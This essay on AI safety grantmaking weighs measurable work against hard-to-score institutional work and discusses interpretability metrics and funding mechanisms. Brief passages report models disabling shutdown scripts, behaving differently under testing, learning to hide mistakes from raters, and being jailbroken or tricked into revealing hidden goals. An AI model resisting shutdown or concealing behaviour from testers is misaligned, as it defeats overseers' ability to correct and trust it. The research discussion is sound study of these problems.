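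Some well-understood problems don't delay dangerously capable AI. One reader doubted that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On that view, if Carlsmith improves the document, dangerously capable AI arrives just as soon but behaves somewhat better. The reader also thought the best time to work on existential risk is probably when it is most legible, shortly before AI becomes dangerously capable, because researchers can then demonstrate the problems in real models and test their solutions. The reader conceded that the problems will also be less neglected by then.

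### Solutions that make hidden problems worse

Wentworth largely agrees with Dai's conclusion but gives a different reason. He worries that the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and doesn't worry much that the progress gives people unfounded confidence. His main example is RLHF. Training a model on human ratings makes it visibly more polite and useful. But the model can also earn a high rating by hiding a mistake from the rater, and the training then reinforces the concealment.

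Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's version of the argument because it implies that people should avoid a plainly good change in case others respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the two cases differed because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous.

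Wentworth's version doesn't require developers to wait. Suppose the extra staff solve the legible problem in year 7 with a method that makes the illegible one harder to detect. Developers who deploy in year 8 regardless will then release a system that has only the illegible problem, but in a more dangerous form. That could be better or worse than releasing it with both problems. His version also doesn't count against all work on legible problems, because some methods hide less than others. A filter that screens a model's answers for weapons instructions leaves the model itself unchanged. Training the model until testers stop finding such answers may remove the behaviour, or may teach the model to show it only when nobody is testing.

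## The case for institutional and epistemic work that has no score

Dai wants people to convince company leaders that problems the leaders overlook are real, but someone could do that well for years without any metric showing it. If funders prefer results that they can see quickly and credit to one grantee, they will fund too little of this work, even where it would do the most good. The argument predates AI safety and began in a debate about charity and politics.

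### The institutional critique

In the mid-2010s several critics accused effective altruists of perfecting charity while taking political and economic institutions for granted. Effective altruists replied that their principles allowed for political change, and that they would support it wherever it did the most good. In 2018 the philosopher Alexander Dietz looked for a flaw in the principles themselves. He imagined two people who each choose whatever does the most good, given what the other chooses. If both back an ambitious project, the result is worth 2. If both back a modest one, it is worth 1, and if they back different projects, it is worth nothing. Someone who expects the other to choose the modest project does the most good by choosing it too, so the pair can end up with 1 when they could have had 2.

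Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, answers that two people who both want the best outcome would talk to each other, and that effective altruists already do so on forums and at conferences. He also doubts that real politics resembles the game. Dietz's tentative example was Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which already had so much money that one more donor could expect to raise her chances slightly, and several donors could expect to raise them roughly in proportion to their number.

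Broi blames the movement's working methods instead. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar spent on a problem achieves less than the one before, because people take the easy opportunities first. This assumption is the reason for treating neglectedness as a good sign. But some projects may achieve almost nothing until they reach a critical mass, and then achieve a great deal. Broi calls these systemic interventions, and he changes Dietz's numbers to show how two donors could miss one:

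| | Second donor backs the systemic project | Second donor backs the easy project |
|---|---|---|
| First donor backs the systemic project | 2 | 0.6 |
| First donor backs the easy project | 0.6 | 1 |

A donor who considers only what her own money can do expects nothing from the systemic project and 0.6 from the easy one. If both donors reason this way, together they get 1 when they could have had 2. Each should have considered how likely the other was to join the systemic project. With these numbers, it is the better bet if that chance exceeds about 22%. Donors who always take the easiest wins also have no reason to save for something larger.

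Nobody knows where the critical mass lies. Suppose a law will pass once campaigners have spent enough, and a funder thinks the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $20 million. Each million then raises the chance of success by the same five percentage points, so saving up gains nothing. Returns increase only while the next million is more likely to be decisive than the last one was. Broi accepts that expected returns on political work may well diminish. He identifies a kind of work the movement might overlook, but leaves open whether any worthwhile systemic intervention exists and how far grantmakers rely on the assumption he criticises.

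Broi's argument isn't about measurement either, since a campaign that needs a critical mass may end in a law that anyone can look up. The part most relevant to AI safety is his suggestion that easy wins can make deeper change harder. In an example he takes from another philosopher, Kissel, a charity starts providing a service that the state provides badly. The poor people who were most likely to lobby the state switch to the charity, so the state faces less pressure to improve. Dai's argument has the same structure, with developers in place of the state.

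### Asking for proof first

*Is Our Focus on Measurement Limiting Our Impact?* (2025) criticizes the focus on measurement by comparing handing out bednets against malaria with reforming a country's health system. A charity can work out the cost of each malaria case that its nets prevent. Reform might also prevent the next disease, but it takes years and its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. The post argues that effective altruists will almost always choose the nets. When a reader asked for a proven example of the alternative, the author replied that this demand was itself the problem, because funders who want quantitative evidence before they try something new may never run the experiments that would produce it.

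An example shows when this argument works. Suppose a funder has $20 million and a proven programme that does one unit of good per million dollars. An unproven approach has a 10% chance of doing five units per million dollars, and otherwise does nothing. The funder could spend $2 million testing the unproven approach, then put the remaining $18 million into whichever option looks better.

| | Expected units of good |
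|---|---|
| No trial | 20 |
| Trial, and the funder can tell whether it worked | 26 |
| Trial, and the funder can't tell | 19 |

The trial will probably fail, but it is well worth its cost if the funder can tell whether the approach worked. If nobody can ever tell, the trial is just a donation to something that looked worse than the alternative. The argument is therefore much stronger for work that is untested but testable than for work that can't be tested. Health reform may be testable, since people can eventually see whether a country's death rates fall, but three years of advice to a regulator may not be.

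An Open Philanthropy employee who works on AI agreed with the author that effective altruists are too inclined to think a worthwhile project must be able to win a debate against every critic. But the employee thought AI work couldn't suffer from too much measurement in the way the post describes, because the problem is so strange and has so few precedents. If that is right, a shortage of institutional work on AI must have some cause other than a preference for measurable work.

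### Ideas without advocates

One commentator on AI safety has claimed that funding is heavily biased towards technical work, probably in large part because its success is easier to judge. They gave no figures, and thought that judging progress on big problems was only a bit harder than judging narrow technical work. Ease of judgement also can't explain why funders would prefer some kinds of hard-to-score work to others. Advocates complain that funders pay for policy papers and neglect lobbying campaigns, even though a paper's effect is about as hard to judge as a campaign's.

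In mid-2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money, made the fullest version of this complaint. He argued that research has almost no political power on its own. He estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so an idea makes no progress unless someone drafts it as a bill and keeps bringing it to the right offices. He listed eleven policies, several of them years old, that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail or taken to decision-makers. He thought more advocates would start to clear this backlog, which more research would add to.

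To explain why funders kept paying for research, he looked up the careers of the people who make AI safety grants at five large funders. He counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style thinkers and five political advocates, or nearly four to one. Only one person was clearly an experienced advocate. The other four came from giving half credit for each of five borderline cases, which included posts that one funder had yet to fill, and 15% credit for each of ten people with a little political experience. The ratio falls to about two to one if the borderline cases all count as advocates, and rises to almost nine to one if they all count as researchers.

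Researchers are in the majority on any of these counts, but that doesn't explain the funders' decisions, because a funder with good reasons to put research first would also hire researchers. The director also had an obvious stake in the answer, because all five funders had turned down applications from his group. Open Philanthropy told him that it had doubts about the group's political skills and lobbying record, and that money for organisations that lobby is scarce, partly because donors get less favourable tax treatment. A former employee later acknowledged that the group had made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly.

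The available numbers are a poor measure of what the group achieved. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The former employee who reported these figures believed the work was worthwhile, but admitted that nobody really knows what difference it made. The meetings were building relationships that might matter later, and the group closed before an occasion to use them arose.

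### Telling good advocacy from bad

If success leaves no trace, a group that prevented a bad law looks the same as one that did nothing. Funders then have to rely on how persuasive applicants are and who already knows them, and when they choose badly, they see no disappointing result to learn from. Asking for more unscored work is in effect asking funders to make larger bets with less chance of learning from them.

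Advocacy can also do damage. A failed research project usually only wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can tie AI safety to one political party or lock in a badly designed law, which makes it harder for every other group to succeed. Funders therefore have good reason to demand more of advocates than of researchers. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy accepted the risk but argued that AI was going to become a political issue with or without safety advocates, so their involvement should be judged against a debate without them. This is a fair argument for having some advocates, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether a particular group would make the debate better or worse.

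Defenders of patient, uncertain philanthropy can point to some very large successes. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours concedes that grants in this field are often hard to judge. It also cites the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the birth control pill. But these successes were picked in hindsight, and we don't know how many other grants failed. They also eventually produced results that anyone could see. They are good evidence for waiting longer before judging a project, but weaker evidence for funding projects that nobody will ever be able to judge.

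The director of the Center for AI Policy wanted funders to use more scores, and his account implies that advocacy suffers because they measure too little. He had spent five years helping counties award grants for homelessness services, where applicants earned points under a written rubric for results such as getting clients health insurance. He thought AI safety funders were choosing by instinct, which let them favour familiar kinds of work without noticing, and that with a rubric they would have to say what they valued. They could still overrule the total, as long as they wrote down why.

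One grantmaker objected that advocates who earned points for meetings would schedule hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. The director replied that funders could also award points for the quality of meetings, and that restaurants don't find ways to cheat on a food inspector's checklist. But clean dishes and fresh food are most of what a food inspector cares about, while a meeting matters only if it eventually changes a decision. A rubric can make a funder's prejudices easier to spot, but it measures only milestones, as does the tracking that Lewars recommends.

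### Curves and turns

Some funders have given up on an agreed score and try to make better use of individual judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recruits evaluators with different views and asks each how much good the next dollar would do at every applicant. The answer usually falls as the applicant gets more money, so each evaluator in effect draws a downward curve for each applicant. An algorithm then allocates money on behalf of each evaluator in turn, following that evaluator's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

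Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each direct $100,000 in steps of $50,000. The applicants are the two teams from the start of the first section, one advising a regulator and the other lowering a jailbreak rate. Ana and Ben value each successive $50,000 like this:

| | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: advisers | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: jailbreak team | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
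| Ben: advisers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: jailbreak team | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the advisers, because she values it at 8 there and at 6 with the jailbreak team. Ben gives $50,000 to the jailbreak team. On her second turn, Ana values another $50,000 at 6 for the advisers and 5 for the jailbreak team, so she chooses the advisers again. Ben chooses the jailbreak team again, and each team ends up with $100,000. If Ana had a third turn, she would switch to the jailbreak team, because the advisers would already have most of the money she thinks they can use well.

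A committee that averaged the two sets of curves would have given the advisers nothing, because their first $50,000 has an average value of 4, below the 4.5 for the jailbreak team's fourth $50,000. The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This suits hard-to-score work, because Ana doesn't have to prove its value to Ben.

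In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this simulated evaluator accounted for most of the money recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got almost all of its $1.6 million from one of the three groups of evaluators, perhaps partly because of the order of the turns, since an evaluator has less reason to fund a project that another has already covered. The method does fund work that has no benchmark, as the largest recommendation of the round, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI.

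The algorithm detects conviction. Ana's curve reflects everything she knows about the advisers, including things she could never put in a rubric, but if she is wrong about them, the algorithm will carry out her mistake. The more evaluators there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be badly wrong about any given project. If each of twelve evaluators independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful campaign for an excellent one, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 46%. This is tolerable for research, because a bad project mostly wastes Ana's share of the money, but it is more worrying for advocacy, where her mistake could hurt projects that Ben supports.

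The fund ran into a version of this problem in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the organisation running the process declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended, and acknowledged causing confusion and delays. It said it didn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. It has since asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect is disputed. Outside reviewers can catch a danger that an enthusiastic evaluator missed, but giving them a veto would bring back the committee that left the advisers with nothing.

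Taking turns can also underfund the kind of project Broi has in mind. Suppose the advisers need $100,000 to hire anyone. Ana still values the full amount at 14, but to draw her curve honestly she would now have to value the first $50,000 at 0 and the second at 14. An algorithm that compares only the next $50,000 would send her money to the jailbreak team on every turn, because the advisers' next $50,000 would always be worth 0. She could avoid this by entering 7 for each step, but the advisers might then get only half of what they need if her money runs out.

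Broi's two donors had a different problem: neither knew what the other would do. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that shows funders how they would share the cost of a grant before they commit any money. It divides costs in proportion to each funder's budget. For example, one funder might have $1 million to give and want a project to have up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They would pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger funder would pay the remaining $50,000 alone. A funder who can see that others will join has less reason to settle for the easy project.

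### Prizes for finished work

Funders can also pay for work after somebody has done it. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) offered over $100,000 in prizes for excellent research done during 2026, with no application needed. By November the fund had paid out $75,000, according to Manifund. Its manager, Max Harms, also makes grants in advance. In the first round he chose eight projects from more than 100 applications, according to his post *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*.

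Prizes suit theory and philosophy because a judge can read a finished argument and decide whether it holds up, which is much easier than guessing from a proposal whether someone will think of one. Harms still has to assume that good arguments will make AI systems safer. He is also the only judge, and a fund devoted to corrigibility might be expected to reward people who like the idea. He has tried to guard against this by setting aside prize money for a critic of it.

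Prizes miss people who need money before they start, and people whose honest work produced no results. Wentworth's Alice, who spent months learning why a problem was hard, would have had little to submit. *Lightcone Commons* partly solves the first problem by letting funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, and evaluators in the next round decide the project deserves money, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. People who back projects that later evaluators like can keep making grants, while the others run out. This tests whether someone can predict other evaluators' opinions, and those evaluators may share the same blind spots.

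A prize for institutional work needs an event that a judge can recognise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered between $5 million and $20 million for initiating independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, to look for security risks before the companies deploy their models. It will be easy to see whether such an inspection has happened, but harder to tell whether it made the companies safer or whether they would have agreed to it without the winner's efforts. Much of the best work by the regulator's advisers would never qualify, because talking an official out of a bad idea produces no event to judge.

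Prizes have another weakness where advocacy can backfire. A prize can't fall below zero, so it rewards good luck without penalizing harm. A campaign that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 30 units of harm does 10 units of net harm on average, yet an advocate who hopes for a prize has an incentive to run it. A funder who pays in advance can at least refuse to fund it.

### A reserved share

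The simplest remedy is to set money aside for this work. *Is Our Focus on Measurement Limiting Our Impact?* suggests that a fund might put 70% of its budget into proven, measurable work and 30% into risky attempts at systemic change. The advisers would no longer have to compete for money with a jailbreak team that has a graph to show, and the funder would run some of the trials that couldn't happen if it demanded proof first.

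One reader of the post pointed out that a fund should care more about the balance of the whole field than that of its own budget. Suppose the ideal split for a field is 70% measurable work and 30% hard-to-score work, and other funders spend $76 million on the first and $4 million on the second. A new fund with $20 million that copied the ideal split would raise the hard-to-score share to only 10%. If it spent all its money on hard-to-score work, the share would reach 24%, still below the ideal. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as a fund that thinks others are choosing badly within one of the two categories. Several funds reasoning this way without consulting each other could also push the hard-to-score share above the ideal.

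Nobody has a good way to choose the reserved share, whether 30% or another figure, because the right share depends on how much good the unmeasured work does, which nobody can measure. Groups with poor results might also present their work as unmeasurable to qualify for the reserved money. The funder would then have to check whether each applicant's work really can't produce evidence or the applicant would just rather not collect it. The advisers would still have to compete with everyone else who wanted part of the 30%, and the funder would have no measured results to compare them by.

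## The case that measurable progress is evidence of tractability

Defenders of measurement prefer problems where a score improves with effort, because they expect more effort on those problems to bring further progress. By contrast, anyone who funds advisers to a regulator has to accept that their work may never show a result. Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely agrees with the defenders, but after its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, it warns that researchers can easily fool themselves by improving the wrong score.

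### Proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) tells researchers to begin with a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making AGI go well. One example is stopping future models from acting differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers also need a proxy task, an objective task that they can attempt on today's models. For example, they could take a current model that behaves better when it notices a test, as one Claude model did, and try to suppress that difference in behavior.

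The team judges a proxy task by whether success would make researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, the researchers need a different task.

A proxy task doesn't have to be a benchmark. In one experiment the team admires, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This tests whether people can understand what is happening inside a model, which is the purpose of interpretability. The team admits that the test was imperfect, because the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a sophisticated document search could find the answer.

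Sometimes a single prediction is enough to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was just confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. That explanation predicts that the model would stop resisting if told that shutdown took priority, and with that instruction it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation holds for Gemini but perhaps not for every model.

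In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said research can go wrong by producing findings that are false or findings that are true but useless. An objective task helps protect against false findings, and a link to a North Star goal helps protect against useless ones.

### The sparse autoencoder case

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, and many researchers think a model stores each concept as a pattern spread across the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns, often tens of thousands of them, and rebuilds each list by adding a few together. Researchers hoped that each pattern would represent something a person could recognize, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

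Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so nobody could check the dictionary directly. Researchers instead scored an autoencoder on how few patterns it used at a time and how accurately it rebuilt the activations. A common measure of accuracy is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ variance of the original activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder did no better than always guessing the average.

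The DeepMind team found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately without using more patterns. Nanda called the metrics "pretty mediocre" but recalled the attitude of the time as "this is a number and we can try to do better". Perfect reconstruction would have been a breakthrough, but it seemed highly unrealistic. The team couldn't say how small the error had to be, or what new things people could do with a slightly better autoencoder.

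Members of the team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, then tried a task that matters outside autoencoder research. They wanted to detect when a user was asking for help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguised the request. They predicted that a classifier using a few patterns from an autoencoder would not depend on accidental features of its training examples, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that weighs all the activations directly. The unfamiliar prompts included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

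The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless prompts in the unfamiliar set. A classifier with one autoencoder pattern couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 patterns, it fitted them well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

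The autoencoder did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They fixed the dataset before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder. They also found it hard to decide how much weight to give one failure. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even an ideal autoencoder could do worse than the probe.

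A broader test gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) concluded that researchers need to compare interpretability methods with strong, simple alternatives on practical tasks. The less formal *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, describes 113 classification datasets, including one for predicting whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. Adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods gave no advantage, even when data was scarce or many labels were wrong. Newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores but didn't classify significantly better.

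The same account describes early successes that disappeared. Autoencoder classifiers beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets at first. The figure rose to 19.6% when the researchers let the classifiers combine information from every word of a text, then fell to 8.7% when a standard method could do the same. One reader objected that the study examined the same layer of the model for every task, which could handicap even a perfect autoencoder. The person who replied agreed in principle but doubted that this would make a big difference.

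The DeepMind team lowered the priority of autoencoder research. It still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods usually do better.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading reconstruction scores can be. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns so they could compare each autoencoder's dictionary with the truth. In a version where some patterns were much more common than others, all four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true patterns and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common patterns, which do the most to improve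 reconstruction.

The same researchers then trained autoencoders on the activations of real language models, but fixed some parts of the autoencoders at random values or kept them close to random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 for classification, compared with 0.72. They scored slightly higher than normal ones on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Their remaining parts could still learn, so the result doesn't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing. But a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts if one built largely around random patterns can score almost as well.

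### How much an improving score proves

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a problem is tractable, meaning here that more work would solve a useful share of it. After seeing how a project turns out, the funder can update that estimate with Bayes' rule:

new estimate = 0.3a ÷ (0.3a + 0.7b)

Here a is the chance of that outcome if the problem is tractable, and b is its chance if the problem isn't. The numbers below are invented.

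| What the funder sees | a | b | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score improves that seldom improves on intractable problems | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| The same score fails to improve | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10% |
| A score improves that usually improves anyway | 0.8 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Hard-to-score work shows no progress | 0.8 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Hard-to-score work shows clear progress | 0.2 | 0.05 | 63% |

With a good measure, the funder learns a lot from either result. An improvement doubles the estimate, and a failure cuts it to 10%, which may be low enough to stop funding the work. If the score usually improves anyway, even a large improvement hardly changes the estimate. Reconstruction scores seem to have had this problem, since researchers could improve them without making autoencoders more useful for classification.

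The figures for hard-to-score work support both sides of the debate. A funder who sees no progress from the advisers after three years should lower the estimate only from 30% to 27%, because that was likely even if they were doing well, so cutting them off for lack of results would be a mistake. But the funder has learned almost nothing, and could go on paying for a hopeless project for a long time. Clear progress from the advisers would be as convincing as in the first row, but the funder can expect to see it only about 10% of the time, compared with 38% for the project with the good measure.

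Even a good measure is poor evidence if researchers can choose it from several after seeing the results. Suppose a team tries five independent measures, each of which has a 20% chance of improving on an intractable problem. The chance that at least one improves is about 67%. If the team reports only the best one, the funder's estimate that the problem is tractable should rise to about 39% instead of 63%. Something similar briefly misled Kantamneni and colleagues when autoencoders seemed to outperform other methods on very noisy datasets. They were comparing the best results, chosen after seeing the test scores. When they had to choose a method beforehand using separate data, they could no longer reliably pick the better one.

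Under the DeepMind team's advice, researchers who begin by exploring freely may choose a proxy task afterwards to fit what they found. This is reasonable if the task is hard to pass by luck, such as predicting the effect of a change they haven't made yet. An improvement they find by looking through old results is much weaker evidence.

Tractability is also only one of three factors, alongside importance and neglectedness. Suppose more money would solve the same share of either problem if that problem is tractable, and none of it otherwise. With a 63% chance of being tractable, against 27% for the hard-to-score problem, the problem with the good measure has about 2.4 times the expected tractability. The hard-to-score problem would still be the better choice if it were three times as important and equally neglected. If the measured problem's score would probably have improved anyway, its advantage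 is only about 1.2 to 1, and a small difference in importance or neglectedness could reverse the choice.

### Building measures that can fail

Some defenders go further and say that a metric can make a problem tractable. Two AI safety researchers advise their colleagues to work at "the edge of chaos", where a problem has enough structure to make progress on but still has easy discoveries left. They think much work on distant risks is too chaotic, because nobody knows which systems the danger will come from and researchers struggle to make headway. Their example of work at the edge is designing a metric. People struggle to tell whether they are making progress until a metric exists. The metric then lets them compare ideas quickly and draws others to the problem.

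This is a good reason to pay people to build measures, though attracting more researchers helps only if the measure captures the right problem. The same two researchers suggest keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet and checking it as AI changes. The DeepMind team likewise prefers to wait when the only available proxy tasks are very poor, as with detecting deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Waiting makes sense if researchers will still have time once the problem becomes measurable, but they may not have time for the problems that worry Dai.

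Research on adversarial attacks shows what can happen when a field has many bad measures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to protect image classifiers from deliberately altered inputs. Researchers published defences with impressive numbers, and others then broke more than 50 of these defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous testing, and they recommend better measurement.

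They expect language models to make the problem worse. Automatic attacks on these models are weak, and human jailbreakers still outperformed them when the paper appeared. A defence can therefore seem strong because the attacks were poor. This could explain the jailbreak team's fall from 12% to 3% if its 500 prompts were easy to block. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges do only slightly better than guessing.

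Schwinn and colleagues want some researchers to work on narrower problems with clear answers, such as detecting slurs, which is much easier than judging harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack can extract the key. Because they know a successful input exists, a failed attack shows a weakness in the attack method, and nobody has to argue about whether the model's output was harmful.

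Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tasks can create a false sense of security. People have jailbroken leading models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely. They found these weaknesses by studying real systems; automatic attacks hadn't revealed them. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present narrow tasks as a complement to studying real systems. The hidden-key test should be useful to a funder who wants to know whether attack methods are improving, but it would be little help in judging whether a company's chatbot is safe.

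### Goals that are hard to measure

Defenders of measurement have also responded to the claim that the most important goals can't be measured. Katja Grace addresses a common objection to proposals that depend on measuring something difficult, and argues that if the difficult thing is the goal itself, even a poor estimate is better than ignoring it. A chief executive would sound ridiculous telling shareholders that, because nobody can know exactly which decisions raise the company's value, the company will concentrate on ending meetings on time. Grace allows that intuition may sometimes do better than explicit calculation, but she argues that people who prefer it for that reason are still estimating the goal, and could combine their intuition with other estimates.

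Grace's argument supports estimating the goal itself and gives no special support to convenient proxies. A jailbreak rate may be such a proxy, like ending meetings on time. The argument supports the advisers at least as well, since a funder can roughly guess how much three years of advice will improve a regulation. The curves that Ana and Ben draw for their grants are estimates of this kind. Grace's argument gives a funder no reason to drop the advisers just because the guess is rough.

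An animal advocate makes a different argument, about accountability. He says intuition is a very poor guide to which charities work, and that some do a hundred times as much good as others. A charity that serves people can put those people in charge and let them say what they need. Chickens can't attend a strategy meeting or complain about a campaign, so he thinks measured results matter twice as much in his field. Without measured results, he warns, people can win funding by talking and networking.

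AI safety is partly in the same position, because many of the people it is meant to protect haven't been born and can't dismiss a bad charity. But an animal charity can often count the hens that left cages after a campaign, while a group trying to prevent a rare catastrophe usually has to measure something much further from its goal. A persuasive applicant can exploit a weak proxy as easily as a funder's trust. The advocate also wants reliable ways to measure public attitudes to animals and the strength of the movement's institutions. For AI safety, that would mean developing better evidence about institutional work instead of funding only work that already has a metric.

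### Curiosity and understanding

Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) also defended open-ended research, comparing the state of interpretability to a 17th-century transformation in Venetian glassmaking.

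The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It recommends setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that could confirm any findings. Its post also describes a counterexample, in which researchers studying how AI assistants represent their own character spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern in the activations that researchers could test as a defence against jailbreaks. The team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with proxy tasks. It attributes their success to unusually good judgement and access to new models, which most researchers lack.

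*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work judged by proxy tasks will gradually stop producing understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers who do it must compete with people who use easier methods that skip this step. The projects that survive will be those that beat the easier methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. This could well happen if funders reward only the final score. Experiments like the hidden-goal test partly avoid this, because participants have to find out something about the model. But claims to understand a model also need to be tested, since researchers were too confident that reconstruction scores measured something close to understanding.

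Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand neural networks completely, but he also thinks the field needs good measures. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he published four days after the DeepMind post, describes a test in which researchers replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations. If the explanations are good, the model should work as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually tighten them. Gao notes that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that repeats an old result under a stricter test looks no more impressive than the original, even though the field would learn more from it.

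### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

A reviewer of the DeepMind framework asked in June 2026 how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its North Star. The team had already warned about Goodhart's law, using the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

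The team tells researchers to question their proxy tasks regularly by asking how a task could diverge from the real goal, trying it on different data, and changing or replacing it when it no longer fits. The reviewer found this too vague because it leaves open when and how researchers should check, and who should be responsible. People who have spent a year improving a score aren't the best judges of whether it still matters. The team does suggest discussing progress with someone outside the project, which helps if that person is willing to tell the researchers their work was wasted.

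The autoencoder case suggests a more definite check. Researchers can keep a second task that nobody is trying to improve, and look at it whenever the first score rises. Reconstruction scores rose while classification barely changed, which was a clear warning. The check would be especially useful for the approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which would train AI assistants on proxy tasks such as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations. With so much training on one task, an assistant has many chances to learn shortcuts, and it might then describe thoughts that the model never had.

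Testing a method on a second task won't reveal a problem that both tasks share, and all the tasks use today's models. For example, one way to extract a model's secrets is to write the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works surprisingly well, but a reader of the DeepMind post expected it to fail on smarter models that recognize the trick. He suggested teaching a current model about the trick and retrying it. If the method fails on that model, researchers will know not to rely on it later, even though it gets excellent scores now.

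## Does rewarding measured results reduce unmeasured work?

Researchers can learn a lot from a well-chosen measure, but funders and employers also use such measures to decide whom to pay. This could draw people away from unmeasured work even if every score were accurate, so the worry is separate from Goodhart's law.

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute about schools. Reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores and expected them to teach harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, because the tests didn't cover them. The usual economic model couldn't represent the opponents' argument because it gave a worker only one task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom added more.

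### One researcher with two tasks

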